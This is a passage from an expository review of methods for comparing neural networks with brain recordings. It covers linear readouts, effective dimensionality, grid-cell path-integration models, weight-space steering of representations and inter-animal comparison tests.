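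The extra units do have a cost when data are limited, because the readout must learn to ignore them. In ordinary regression with *k* independent, normally distributed features and *n* fitting pictures, the expected error from imprecise weights is the noise variance times *k* / (*n* − *k* − 1). If a neuron's noise has the same variance as its signal, the models can expect to predict the following shares of the signal:

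| Pictures used for fitting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With 200 pictures, Model B is no better than always predicting the average, but with 10,000, the two models are almost impossible to tell apart. Larger datasets make a one-way score less sensitive to features that the brain lacks.

The readout can even use such features. Suppose a neuron's response is *x*, and a model has one unit that computes *x* + *z* and another that computes *z*. Subtracting the second from the first predicts the neuron perfectly. The prediction depends on the *z* unit, but *z* cannot be recovered from the neuron's response. This seems to happen in practice too. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* cites earlier work which found that some model dimensions that help predict brain responses cannot be recovered from brain activity.

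Ivanova and colleagues summarize the main finding about convolutional networks and the ventral stream by calling their representations "similar up to a linear transformation". That description would fit Model A but not Model B. To establish similarity in both directions, researchers also have to predict the network from the brain. That test is limited because experimenters record from only a small fraction of an area's neurons, so a feature missing from the recordings may still be present in the brain.

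### How different layers reach the same score

As mentioned earlier, *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* traces the error of a ridge readout to two factors: how well a layer's directions match the brain's, and how much variance they have. The full formula is:

error = Σᵢ *W*ᵢ*E*ᵢ, where *E*ᵢ = κ² / [(1 − γ)(*p*λᵢ + κ)²]

The sum runs over the layer's principal directions. λᵢ is the layer's variance along direction *i*, and *p* is the number of fitting pictures. *W*ᵢ is the share of the variance in the neural responses that lines up with that direction, so the *W*'s add up to 1. *E*ᵢ is the error that remains for each unit of this variance. The other two quantities are the same for every direction:

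κ = α + κ Σᵢ λᵢ / (*p*λᵢ + κ)

γ = Σᵢ *p*λᵢ² / (*p*λᵢ + κ)²

κ works like an effective penalty, which can be well above zero even when the ridge penalty α is tiny. A total error of 0 means perfect prediction, and an error of 1 means that the readout has learned nothing. Since λᵢ is in the denominator of *E*ᵢ, the error falls fastest along directions in which the layer varies most.

The next table shows the formula's results for three invented layers, each with 1,000 directions, when the ridge penalty is almost zero. In the uneven layers, 100 directions have far more variance than the other 900.

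| Layer | Neural variance along the 100 strong directions | Error with 200 pictures | Error with 500 pictures | Error with 800 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: all directions equally strong | None are stronger | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Uneven, poor match | 28% | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Uneven, good match | 80% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

With 500 pictures, the first two layers have the same error for different reasons. The even layer predicts half of the response along every direction. The uneven one predicts the part along its strong directions almost perfectly and does worse than the even layer on the rest. Their tie also depends on the number of pictures. With 200, the even layer is ahead, and with 800 the uneven one is slightly better. (An error above 1 is possible because the part of the response along weak directions acts like noise and distorts the fit. A larger penalty would reduce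 this.)

The researchers tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks, using macaque recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. Its predictions accounted for about 97% of the variation in the measured errors in V4 and IT, and about 90% in V1 and V2. They also found that the ranking of real layers could change with the number of pictures used for fitting. Among the layers they plotted for IT, one late layer of ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, had the lowest error with few fitting pictures and the highest with many.

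To compare errors of the same size, they split each one into two numbers, a radius and a dimension:

error = radius × √dimension

The dimension measures how many directions share the error, and the radius measures the overall size of the separate terms. An error of 0.5 can come from 25 directions that each contribute 0.02, which gives a radius of 0.1 and a dimension of 25, or from four directions that each contribute 0.125, which gives a radius of 0.25 and a dimension of 4.

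This distinction separated two versions of ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool a network. They predicted V2, V4 and IT about equally well, but the resistant network's errors were concentrated in fewer directions. Overall, though, layers with the same error varied less than the researchers had expected, so the networks people actually use may differ less than the theory allows.

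#### Which property makes the difference?

Researchers can also use the formula to calculate the error that would result from combining the λ's of one layer with the *W*'s of another, an experiment that would be impossible with the networks themselves.

For ResNet50 and IT, the *W*'s from the trained network gave a much lower error than those from the untrained one, regardless of which network the λ's came from. Training therefore lowered the error mainly by changing which differences between pictures the layer represents, rather than how evenly it spreads its variance. This is better evidence for an effect of training than a higher score alone, because a layer's score could also rise from a change in how evenly it spreads its variance, without the layer representing anything more relevant.

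Early layers predict V1 better than late layers do. In the swapped combinations, this advantage came from the early layers' λ's, and it made little difference which layers supplied the *W*'s. The V1 results are therefore less favourable to the common interpretation of this advantage as a sign that early layers and V1 do the same kind of processing.

The λ's depend on the network and the pictures but not on the neurons. For the 135 texture images used in the V1 recordings, variance was more evenly spread in early layers than in late layers. For the object pictures used in the V4 and IT recordings, it was more evenly spread in late layers. Part of the apparent correspondence between layers and brain areas could therefore come from using different kinds of pictures in different experiments. This explanation fits IT less well, because the advantage of late layers there came mainly from their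 *W*'s.

The theory is limited because it treats neural responses as free of noise. The main analysis also used the same tiny penalty for every layer, whereas most studies choose the penalty by cross-validation.

### Do layers with more dimensions score better?

If a readout can ignore whatever it doesn't need, a layer with many varied features should have an advantage. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, tested this idea using a layer's effective dimensionality:

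effective dimensionality = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

A layer whose variance is split equally among three directions has an effective dimensionality of 3. If one direction has 98% of the variance and the other two have 1% each, the effective dimensionality is 1.04.

Elmoznino and Bonner measured this for 568 layers of 46 convolutional networks, using 10,000 photographs. Layers with higher values predicted responses at 168 sites in macaque IT much better. The link also appeared when they compared only layers at the same position in the same architecture, so depth and the number of units cannot explain it. It held separately for supervised, self-supervised and untrained networks, and for human fMRI responses in an area involved in recognising objects. It was weaker in most other visual areas and absent in monkey V1.

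Their explanation is that a linear map can use whichever of a layer's dimensions help it predict the brain's responses and ignore the rest. A layer with many dimensions can therefore do well even if only some of them overlap with the brain's, while a layer with one dimension can explain at most one dimension of the responses, and only if it is the right one. They point out that layers with many dimensions should generally predict better even if the brain's own representation has few, so the finding doesn't show how many dimensions the brain uses.

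They also conclude that the richness of a network's features explains its success better than the details of its training do.

Other studies have not found the same link everywhere. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* repeated the comparison with its own layers, and Tuckute and colleagues tested the link in auditory cortex. Conwell and colleagues compared trained networks with very different architectures.

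| Comparison | How researchers measured dimensionality | Link with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Elmoznino and Bonner, mostly ResNets | Each filter's activations averaged over all positions | Strong in IT |
| The same networks | All activations | Present but weaker |
| *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, varied networks | All activations | Little or none in any area |
| The same networks | Each filter's activations averaged over all positions | Fairly strong in IT |
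| Conwell and colleagues, varied networks | Positions and filters combined | None among trained networks |
| Tuckute and colleagues, audio networks | As prepared for the readout | Accounts for 19% and 20% of the variation in two fMRI datasets |

Much of the disagreement comes from averaging over positions, which Elmoznino and Bonner do because they want to count the kinds of features in a layer, not the places where they occur. In the spectral study, this averaging restored the link in IT but generally made predictions worse, so it discarded information that the readout could have used. The difference may arise because averaging leaves only one number per filter, which makes useful directions scarce, so having more of them helps. With all activations, most layers may have more than enough directions, so how well they line up with the brain matters more.

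Effective dimensionality also depends on how strong each feature is. A layer with two equally strong, uncorrelated units has an effective dimensionality of 2. Amplifying one unit tenfold reduces it to 1.02, though the layer still contains the same information and ordinary regression would make the same predictions. Elmoznino and Bonner warn that feature scaling differs between architectures, and advise against comparing effective dimensionality across very different ones. This warning is their main reply to Conwell and colleagues, but it also means their own result cannot be a general rule about which networks predict the brain.

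Elmoznino and Bonner, and Tuckute and colleagues, also found the link between dimensionality and scores with RSA, which has no readout that could pick out a few useful features, so the link is probably not just an artefact of flexible readouts. In hearing, dimensionality accounted for 15% and 18% of the variation in RSA scores, only slightly less than in readout scores. Layers with more dimensions were also better at learning 50 new object categories from 50 pictures each, using a simple rule that assigned each new picture to the category with the nearest average. Having many dimensions seems to be useful in itself, at least for convolutional networks, but it is a poor substitute for measuring whether those dimensions match the brain's.

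### Replacing the brain with a known network

Nobody knows which model architecture is correct for a brain, so Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. They then checked whether the highest-scoring model had the same architecture as that network.

They were responding to a familiar problem, which is that very different networks get similar scores. When they scored convolutional networks and transformers on macaque recordings, the standard deviation across networks was 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. V1 was an exception, because networks designed to imitate V1 did clearly better there. Where the scores hardly differed, either all these architectures are about equally good models of the brain, or the method cannot tell them apart.

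The test used six architectures:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks.
- CORnet-S is also convolutional, but it is recurrent.
- ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, which combines information across the picture by attention.
- MLP-Mixer-B/16 divides the picture into patches, then alternately mixes information across patches and across features.

Han and colleagues used each of six architectures in turn as the "brain". They recorded 3,000 units from each of its layers while it processed the 3,200 object pictures from Brain-Score's V4 and IT data, then fitted ridge readouts from all six architectures to those recordings. One of the six always had the same architecture and training data as the target but different starting weights, except when the target was the MLP-Mixer, where it was an exact copy. The test was easier than any test on a real brain, because there was no noise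 and 3,000 units is far more than experimenters usually record from a brain area.

For most target layers, the correct architecture had the highest median score. For several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different architecture scored higher. In other cases the correct architecture scored highest, but its lead was not statistically significant.

The most serious mistake was confusing ResNet18 with CORnet-S. A researcher would conclude from the scores for some layers of ResNet18 that the target was recurrent, which it isn't. Han and colleagues cite a study that made this kind of inference about the brain. It argued for recurrent connections in the ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predicted the stream's responses better. Anatomists have other evidence for such connections, but a small advantage in prediction adds little to it.

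CKA, which fits no readout, did better. It gave the correct architecture the highest score for every target Han and colleagues tested, though some of the wrong ones scored nearly as high. When they included all of a layer's units instead of 3,000, the correct architecture scored highest by a wide margin. CKA also works better on Model B in the earlier example, because the 98 unrelated units change the similarities between pictures and lower the score.

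#### Different pictures and broader questions

The choice of images also affected how clearly the scores separated the right architecture from the wrong ones. Han and colleagues measured this separation by subtracting the wrong architectures' average score from the right architecture's score, then dividing by the sum of the two. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. Photographs and rendered objects gave higher values than the textures and noise images that Brain-Score used for V1 and V2, even for early layers. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, because there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with about 3,000 in each of the other sets.

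No candidate has exactly the brain's architecture, and researchers usually ask broader questions, such as whether the brain does something like convolution or attention. Han and colleagues tested this with 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers as candidates. The targets were two other convolutional networks, VGG13 and ResNet34, and the transformer ViT-L/16. They excluded each target's own architecture from the candidates.

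With linear readouts, the two groups did not differ significantly for three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of ViT-L/16. With CKA, they did not differ significantly for one, seven and seven layers, respectively. Even where the averages differed, individual networks from the two groups often overlapped, so a researcher who compared one convolutional network with one transformer could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

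AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet that had started from different random weights, and sometimes slightly better. So a model can score well below 1 even when its architecture, task and training data all match those of the system it is predicting. Han and colleagues suspect that regression scores may be close to the limit of what they can show about architecture, and suggest testing specific predictions with specially designed pictures. For example, if distant parts of a picture affect each other's processing early on, the system probably doesn't rely only on local connections.

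These mistakes weaken claims about mechanism more than claims about the task. All six networks had learned to classify the same photographs. This training may have given ResNet18 and CORnet-S nearly the same representation, in which case the readout cannot separate them because their features are similar. But reweighting the features in the readout could also hide real differences between the two networks, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

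## Does solving the same task force the same representation?

If only a narrow range of representations can solve a task, networks and brains that solve it should end up alike, and a high alignment score would be good evidence that they share a task. If many different representations solve the task equally well, something other than the task must explain why trained networks resemble each other and the brain.

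### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2024) argue for the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions for networks of a given size. Two solutions to a hard task are therefore more likely to be similar. For example, a network could tell bright photographs from dark ones in many ways, but far fewer ways would let it recognise a thousand kinds of object at any size and angle. If the principle is right, networks that recognise objects well may predict responses in IT because training and evolution were limited to the same few solutions.

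Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models grow and their tasks get harder, because they all approach a shared representation of reality. Huh and colleagues measure similarity by finding each picture's ten nearest neighbours in two models and calculating the share that both models have in common. The hypothesis fits Gokce and colleagues' finding that different architectures reach similar alignment scores after enough training.

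Yamins and Nayebi define "harder" and "fewer", which Cao and Yamins left informal, and prove a version of the principle, using the bends that nonlinear functions put into a network's responses. Suppose one network has the units max(*a*, 0) and max(*b*, 0), and another has max(*a* + *b*, 0) and max(*a* − *b*, 0). Before the nonlinearity, a linear map can turn either network's values into the other's. After the nonlinearity, no linear map can, because max(*a*, 0) bends where *a* = 0, while any weighted sum of the second network's units can bend only where *a* = −*b* or *a* = *b*.

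If two networks match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, their used units must match one to one, apart from scale. A unit counts as used if the stimuli fall on both sides of its bend and the next layer depends on its output. A task's difficulty for a given layer is the smallest number of used units the network needs to solve it. If a task needs at least 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of them must match, but the theorem guarantees only 5% for an easier task that needs 50.

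Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two networks have the same outputs and neither contains redundant units, their units match in earlier layers too, except in vanishingly rare cases. They conclude that convergence between networks and brains is likely to be "mathematically inevitable" for such minimal solutions to hard tasks.

In practice, two networks' outputs agree only approximately, and the mismatch can grow with each step back. If it can grow by the same factor *L* at every step, the guarantee *n* layers back is

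share of matching units ≥ 1 − *e*²*L*²ⁿ / [(1 − θ)²*d*]

where *e* is the mismatch at the output, θ is how accurately units have to match, and *d* is the number of units. With *e* = 0.01, *L* = 2, θ = 0.9 and *d* = 1,000, at least 99% of units must match five layers back. Ten layers back, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing.

The assumption that neither network has redundant units matters even more. Nobody knows whether brains satisfy it, and engineers usually train networks with many more weights than the task needs. Yamins and Nayebi list two open questions: whether the assumption holds, and whether learning might favour the rare exceptions.

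### Grid cells as a test case

Grid cells are a good test of these ideas because the brain's solution is distinctive. These neurons are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which provides input to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice that spans the floor. Grid cells fall into a handful of groups called modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and lattice spacing differs between modules.

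*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that grid cells support path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. For example, mice with disrupted grid cells are worse at it. The shifted lattices make the calculation simple. If one cell is active and the animal steps north, the next active cell should be the one whose lattice is shifted one step north, wherever the animal is in the room.

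The task hypothesis therefore predicts that a network trained to path-integrate will develop grid cells. In 2018, Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to turn a sequence of velocities into coordinates and found units with grid-like and striped firing patterns, though the grids were often square. The same year, Banino and colleagues trained a larger model and reported grid-like units in one of its layers. But Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found that these units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise (*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, 2023).

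Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons by changing what the network had to output and how its units could respond. Their networks output position through simulated place cells, modelled on hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations. They tried three variations on three architectures and found the same pattern in each.

| Simulated place cells | Units inside the network | Firing pattern learned |
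|---|---|---|
| Broad, excited around one location | Any value | Square grids |
| Excited at the centre, suppressed in a surrounding ring | Any value | Irregular, partly repeating |
| Excited at the centre, suppressed in a surrounding ring | Never negative | Hexagonal grids |

The theory behind this result, first presented in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), treats a firing pattern as a sum of waves across the floor. Place cells with a suppressed ring vary most strongly at one spatial frequency, so a network with limited activity does best by representing waves of that frequency. When the units' activity cannot go below zero, combinations of three waves at 60 degrees to one another have an advantage, and these combinations form hexagonal patterns.

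One of the three architectures received place-cell input and did no path integration, but it also developed hexagonal firing, so path integration was not necessary for it. The 2023 paper's abstract nevertheless presents the work as showing that such grids arise in networks trained to path-integrate "under simple biologically plausible constraints".

#### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often training networks on path integration produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, nonlinearity, training algorithm and form of the output. They focused on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold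 for hexagonal symmetry.

Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units. Networks that output position as coordinates or used simple bell-shaped place cells did not develop them. The units appeared reliably only with a kind of place cell that had a suppressed ring, and even then a modest change in its width could make them disappear.

Real place cells have no such ring, and many fire at several locations over areas of different sizes. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells this variety, the networks tracked position just as well but learned no grid cells. The spacing of the grids also depended on the width the researchers had chosen, and almost every network developed only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the earlier researchers had built the known answer into the training target, and that the networks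 would probably not have led anyone to predict grid cells before they were discovered.

Sorscher and colleagues published a reply. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, describe its main points and respond to them:

- The reply took the criticism to be about fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues say that their objection is to output targets that have nothing to do with path integration and that researchers designed to produce grids.
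- The reply reported that grids were robust to the width of the place cells, based on widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 8 to 20 centimetres with networks of the same size and again found that grids were very sensitive to width.
- The reply included code in which bell-shaped place cells led to square grids. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these depended on a high rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and on specific choices of learning rate and training algorithm. Without them, the grids vanished but the network still tracked position.

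#### What path integration does explain

Dorrell and Whittington do not think fine-tuning is a fatal problem, because the brain might use the right settings. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. But they argue that path integration explains a part of the grid code that the hexagonal pattern alone does not.

Models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal lattices, but different cells' lattices have different orientations. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module. If the model must also use its neurons efficiently and distinguish positions in a way that requires nonlinear decoding, several modules can emerge. Only two models have produced several modules as the best solution without having them built in, and both use an objective that Dorrell and Whittington had themselves proposed.

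They conclude that grid cells are an accurate code for position that supports path integration under biological limits, such as low, nonnegative firing rates. The limits matter because place cells are the best code when neurons are plentiful, even if the code must support path integration. The models also don't yet reproduce the brain's mechanism. In standard recurrent networks, units with striped firing patterns do the path integration, and the networks can still do it without their grid cells.

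In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish what the task determines from what it leaves open. Walking north and then east leads to the same place as walking east and then north, so the neural code must also give the same result for either order. If firing rates are also bounded and the code has no edges, they show that population activity must form a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. Recorded activity from grid cells within a module has this shape. But in networks they built with a torus imposed, hexagonal firing appeared only if the torus had an intermediate size. The task can therefore constrain the arrangement of population activity without determining the tuning of single cells.

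One could defend contravariance by saying that path integration is too easy to have only one solution. Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) agree that the task is not constraining enough, and suggest adding demands such as resistance to errors. But if researchers call a task hard only when its solutions agree, no result could disprove the principle. Yamins and Nayebi avoid this problem in theory by measuring difficulty as the smallest number of units that can solve the task, though that number would be difficult to find for a realistic task.

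#### Good predictions without the right cells

In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues reported that path-integrating networks predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as activity from other mice did. But according to Schaeffer and colleagues, such networks learn few grid cells, have only one module and depend on unrealistic place cells.

*No Free Lunch* (2022) suggests that the networks scored well because their activity had many dimensions for the readout to use. Across the five architectures compared, those with higher-dimensional activity scored higher. The paper presents this explanation only as a conjecture, because five architectures is a small sample and the code for the original analysis was not public.

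In this case, the most predictive models did not match key properties of the circuit. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* (2024) argues more broadly that researchers who select networks by their scores may mostly be discovering what suits linear regression. The paper compares this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it.

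Studies of vision disagree about how closely dimensionality and scores are linked, so the general explanation is uncertain, but it isn't needed to understand the mismatch here. A hexagonal lattice is roughly the sum of three striped patterns, so a readout could predict a grid cell's activity by adding the activity of three striped units, even if the network had no grid cells. The score would correctly reflect the information in the network but give a misleading picture of how its units are tuned.

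### The same outputs from different representations

Path integration may be an unusually loose constraint, so it is worth asking whether a network that recognises a thousand kinds of object has similar freedom. The simplest case is a network without nonlinear functions. Its hidden layer computes *W*₁*x* from an input *x*, and its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *G*,

*W*₂*W*₁*x* = (*W*₂*G*⁻¹)(*GW*₁)*x*

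so changing the hidden layer to *GW*₁*x* leaves every output the same, provided that the next weights undo the change. Such a network can also have hidden units that its output ignores, and these can respond to anything. Conversely, two networks with identical hidden layers can compute different functions if their output weights differ.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed networks of this type in *Not all solutions are created equal* and showed that what a network computes and how it represents its inputs can vary independently. This does not contradict the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi, which depend on nonlinearities that linear networks lack. An ordinary linear readout would score the same on *W*₁*x* and *GW*₁*x*, although RSA scores could differ.

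#### How to move the weights

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, looked for similar freedom in large nonlinear networks. They start from a trained network with weights θ₀ and measure how much its outputs change when its weights do:

*L*(θ) = ½ × the average of ‖*f*(θ, *x*) − *f*(θ₀, *x*)‖²

Here *f*(θ, *x*) is the network's output for picture *x*. *L* is zero at the starting point and about ½δᵀ*H*δ after a small change δ. The Hessian *H* is a matrix that describes how sharply *L* curves in each direction. A step of length 0.1 raises *L* by 0.5 in a direction with curvature 100, but by 0.0000005 in a direction with curvature 0.0001. Trained networks usually have a few sharp directions and many nearly flat ones. The nearly flat directions make up the approximate "null space".

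The method repeats these steps:

1. Move the weights a short distance in the flat directions. To steer the network, choose the flat movement that most increases some other quantity, such as the difference between its new and original representations.
2. Take a few ordinary training steps that reduce *L*, to restore the original outputs.
3. Recalculate the flat directions when needed, because they change as the weights move.

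Huang and colleagues applied this to a vision transformer with 22 million weights that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They held its outputs nearly fixed on 512 photographs of places and steered it to reduce the highest similarity between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original. They measured similarity with CKA, which doesn't require fitting a readout.

The weights changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. Yet seven other trained models, and even a network with random weights, were all more similar to the original than the new network was. Damage to the network cannot explain this, because CKA with the original stayed above 0.98 when Huang and colleagues added random noise that reduced accuracy by the same amount.

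The result depends partly on the measure. When they steered the network using shared nearest neighbours, the measure that Huh and colleagues use, it again became less similar to the original than any trained model was, but it stayed more similar than an untrained one. Both measures can also fall when a network amplifies some features relative to others, a change that a linear readout could partly undo. So these results do not show how much of the original representation a readout could still recover.

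Steering can also make networks more alike. Huang and colleagues steered the same transformer towards a larger one and raised the average CKA between the two from 0.78 to 0.96, while the smaller network kept 96% of its predictions on the photographs used to constrain it. The task therefore allows trained networks to be either more or less similar than they usually are.

### Steering a network's IT score

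In an appendix to the same paper, Huang and colleagues applied the method to alignment scores, using Brain-Score's macaque IT recordings and its usual readout, partial least squares. They took the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard and steered one copy to predict IT better and another to predict it worse. Both copies kept at least 94% of the original's classifications.

| Comparison | Difference in IT score |
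|---|---|
| The two steered copies (0.719 and 0.618), on the sites and pictures used for steering | 0.101 |
| The two steered copies, on new sites and new pictures | 0.039 |
| Highest and lowest of seven trained models | 0.075 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that steering one network changed its score by more than switching to a different architecture would. But steering adjusts the network's weights using IT recordings, so some of the change may be specific to those recordings. The change of 0.039 on new sites and pictures is the fairer comparison, and it is about half the spread in scores across models. A second, lower-scoring network's score ranged from 0.546 to 0.627 on pictures held out from steering, so the effect is not limited to the best model.

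Part of the difference may also come from how strongly the networks represent features they already had, because partial least squares with few components favours strong features. Either way, a lead of a few hundredths on this benchmark is weak evidence that one architecture or training task is more brain-like than another. The network steered to do worse still scored 0.618 on IT, but the search covered only networks close to one trained network, and others with the same outputs may score lower.

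### Why do trained networks agree?

Independently trained networks usually resemble one another more closely than this, so if such different solutions exist, ordinary training must rarely find them. Huang and colleagues studied this in small recurrent networks that had to remember three binary values. All 50 networks they trained from different random starting weights ended up with very similar representations. Steering led to many other representations that did the task equally well. Moving through the flat directions without steering also led to a network that stored memories differently. Its activity kept drifting in directions that did not affect the output instead of settling into fixed states.

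When Huang and colleagues resumed ordinary training of the steered networks, the networks did not return to the usual solution. Training can therefore settle on the unusual representations if it starts near them, but it did not reach them from random weights. This suggests that trained networks resemble each other partly because of the training algorithm, as well as the task. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm, tends to find solutions with small weights and few dimensions, so networks could converge on one of these even when the task permits many others.

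Model size may strengthen this tendency. Huang and colleagues found that larger image classifiers had a greater share of flat directions, along which they could change without affecting their outputs. Yet earlier work found that independently trained networks are more alike when they are larger. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh and colleagues suggest that larger models have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. If so, this shared bias could explain why the models agree, and their agreement is not good evidence that the task has only one solution.

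The task still constrains the representation. Classifiers trained on more categories had a smaller share of flat directions, and their outputs became more sensitive to movement along the remaining ones. This supports the contravariance principle, although even the smallest network on the hardest task kept many flat directions. Redundancy explains some of this freedom. In the memory task, steering made it possible to remove 53 of a network's 64 units without reducing accuracy, so the original network had far more units than it needed.

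Some alternative solutions also failed under conditions that training had not covered. One steered memory network lost more information during long delays, and another recovered less well when researchers disturbed its activity. An animal has to cope with both problems, so a fuller description of its task would rule these networks out. But not every alternative is fragile. The vision transformers kept most of their accuracy on sketches and other unusual renderings of objects.

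A match between a network and a brain is harder to attribute to gradient descent than a match between two networks, because brains probably don't learn by the same algorithm. But evolution and learning may also favour solutions that use few resources, a preference built into the grid-cell models as a limit on firing rates. A network could then resemble the brain because both solve the task with few resources, even if other representations would solve it just as well.

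## Which tests are stricter than a one-way linear readout?

A one-way linear readout can give similar scores to quite different networks, so researchers have developed stricter tests. Some compare a network's score with the score another brain would get, some reverse the direction of prediction, and others use specially made stimuli. One study needed no fitted readout.

### Is the network as close to a brain as another brain is?

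Suppose a network predicts a macaque's IT responses with a corrected correlation of 0.6. If another macaque's IT also reaches 0.6, the network predicts them as well as a real brain does, but if it reaches 0.9, the two animals share a lot that the network lacks.

In 2025, Feather and colleagues proposed making this comparison standard and called it the NeuroAI Turing Test. It has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of similarity, such as a linear readout score or RSA.
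2. Apply it to every pair of animals.
3. Apply it to the network and each animal.
4. Test whether the two sets of scores could come from the same distribution. The network passes if they don't differ significantly and it is not systematically less similar to the animals than they are to one another.

The full test applies the same standard to behaviour, but researchers can also test one brain area at a time. On widely used recordings from macaque IT, human visual cortex and mouse visual cortex, the best networks already score about 90% as well as another brain does. In other areas, such as the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, even the best networks do much worse than other animals. Feather and colleagues conclude that the field needs new benchmarks more than small improvements on the widely used ones.

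Comparing brains with each other can also help to interpret possible confounds, such as the backgrounds that Malhotra and Bowers tested. Feather and colleagues argue that such results need an animal-to-animal baseline. If another monkey's IT responses lost as much predictive power as the networks did when the background changed, the lower scores would not be evidence against the networks.

Passing the test is weak evidence when there are few animals. With two monkeys, there are only two scores between animals, one in each direction, and two between the network and the animals. The network would get the two lowest of these four scores by chance one time in six, so a significance test at the usual 5% level could never detect a difference.

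The test is also only as strict as the measure it uses. Feather and colleagues list the rodent entorhinal cortex among the areas where networks come close to the animal-to-animal score. But these are the path-integrating networks that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised for having few grid cells.

### How strict should the map be?

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose comparing networks with brains using the strictest kind of map that still aligns the same brain area in different animals as accurately as possible. If neurons in two animals matched one to one, a network's units should also match the animals' neurons one to one. If the animals match only up to a linear map, it would be unfair to require a closer match from a network.

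Thobani and colleagues first looked for this map in a simulated population, made by training the same network several times from different random weights, with each copy standing in for an animal. Linear regression was only moderately good at predicting one copy's units from the same layer of another. But the units' inputs, before the nonlinear function, were almost linearly related across copies. The copies became less similar after each nonlinearity and more similar again at the next layer's inputs, which they call the "zippering effect".

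A neuron's firing rate corresponds to a unit's output, and its inputs are hard to measure. Thobani and colleagues therefore designed a "zippering transform" that works from outputs:

1. Undo the nonlinearity to recover the first copy's inputs.
2. Use a fitted linear map to predict the second copy's inputs.
3. Apply the nonlinearity again to predict the second copy's outputs.

The simulated units used softplus, a smooth nonlinearity that turns an input *u* into log(1 + *e*ᵘ). Suppose a unit in the second copy always receives the negative of the input to a unit in the first copy.

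| Picture | First unit's input | First unit's output | Second unit's input | Second unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.13 | 2 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.13 | −2 | 0.13 |

No straight line relates the two sets of outputs. The zippering transform recovers the inputs −2, 0 and 2, reverses their signs, and predicts the second unit's outputs exactly.

In the simulated population, this transform predicted units much better than linear regression did. A seven-layer network, trained on a million activity patterns to map one copy onto another, did not do substantially better.

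#### Too strict and too loose

A good map should also distinguish one layer or brain area from another. Thobani and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the average dissimilarity between the same layer in different copies, and *b* is the average dissimilarity between different layers. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| Map | Same layer, *a* | Different layers, *b* | Silhouette score |
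|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| About right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Too loose | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

A map that is too strict makes even the same layer look different in two copies of a network, while one that is too loose makes different layers look alike. Thobani and colleagues found both problems. Soft matching, which pairs individual units but allows populations of different sizes, predicted units and distinguished layers less well than the zippering transform. The seven-layer network predicted units well but separated the layers less clearly.

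Thobani and colleagues then tested the maps on recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice. Because the true nonlinearity of the neurons is unknown, they used an approximate version of the zippering transform. It again predicted better than linear regression, and soft matching did worst. In human fMRI data, ridge regression did best, with the zippering transform close behind. They suggest that fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of the nonlinearity.

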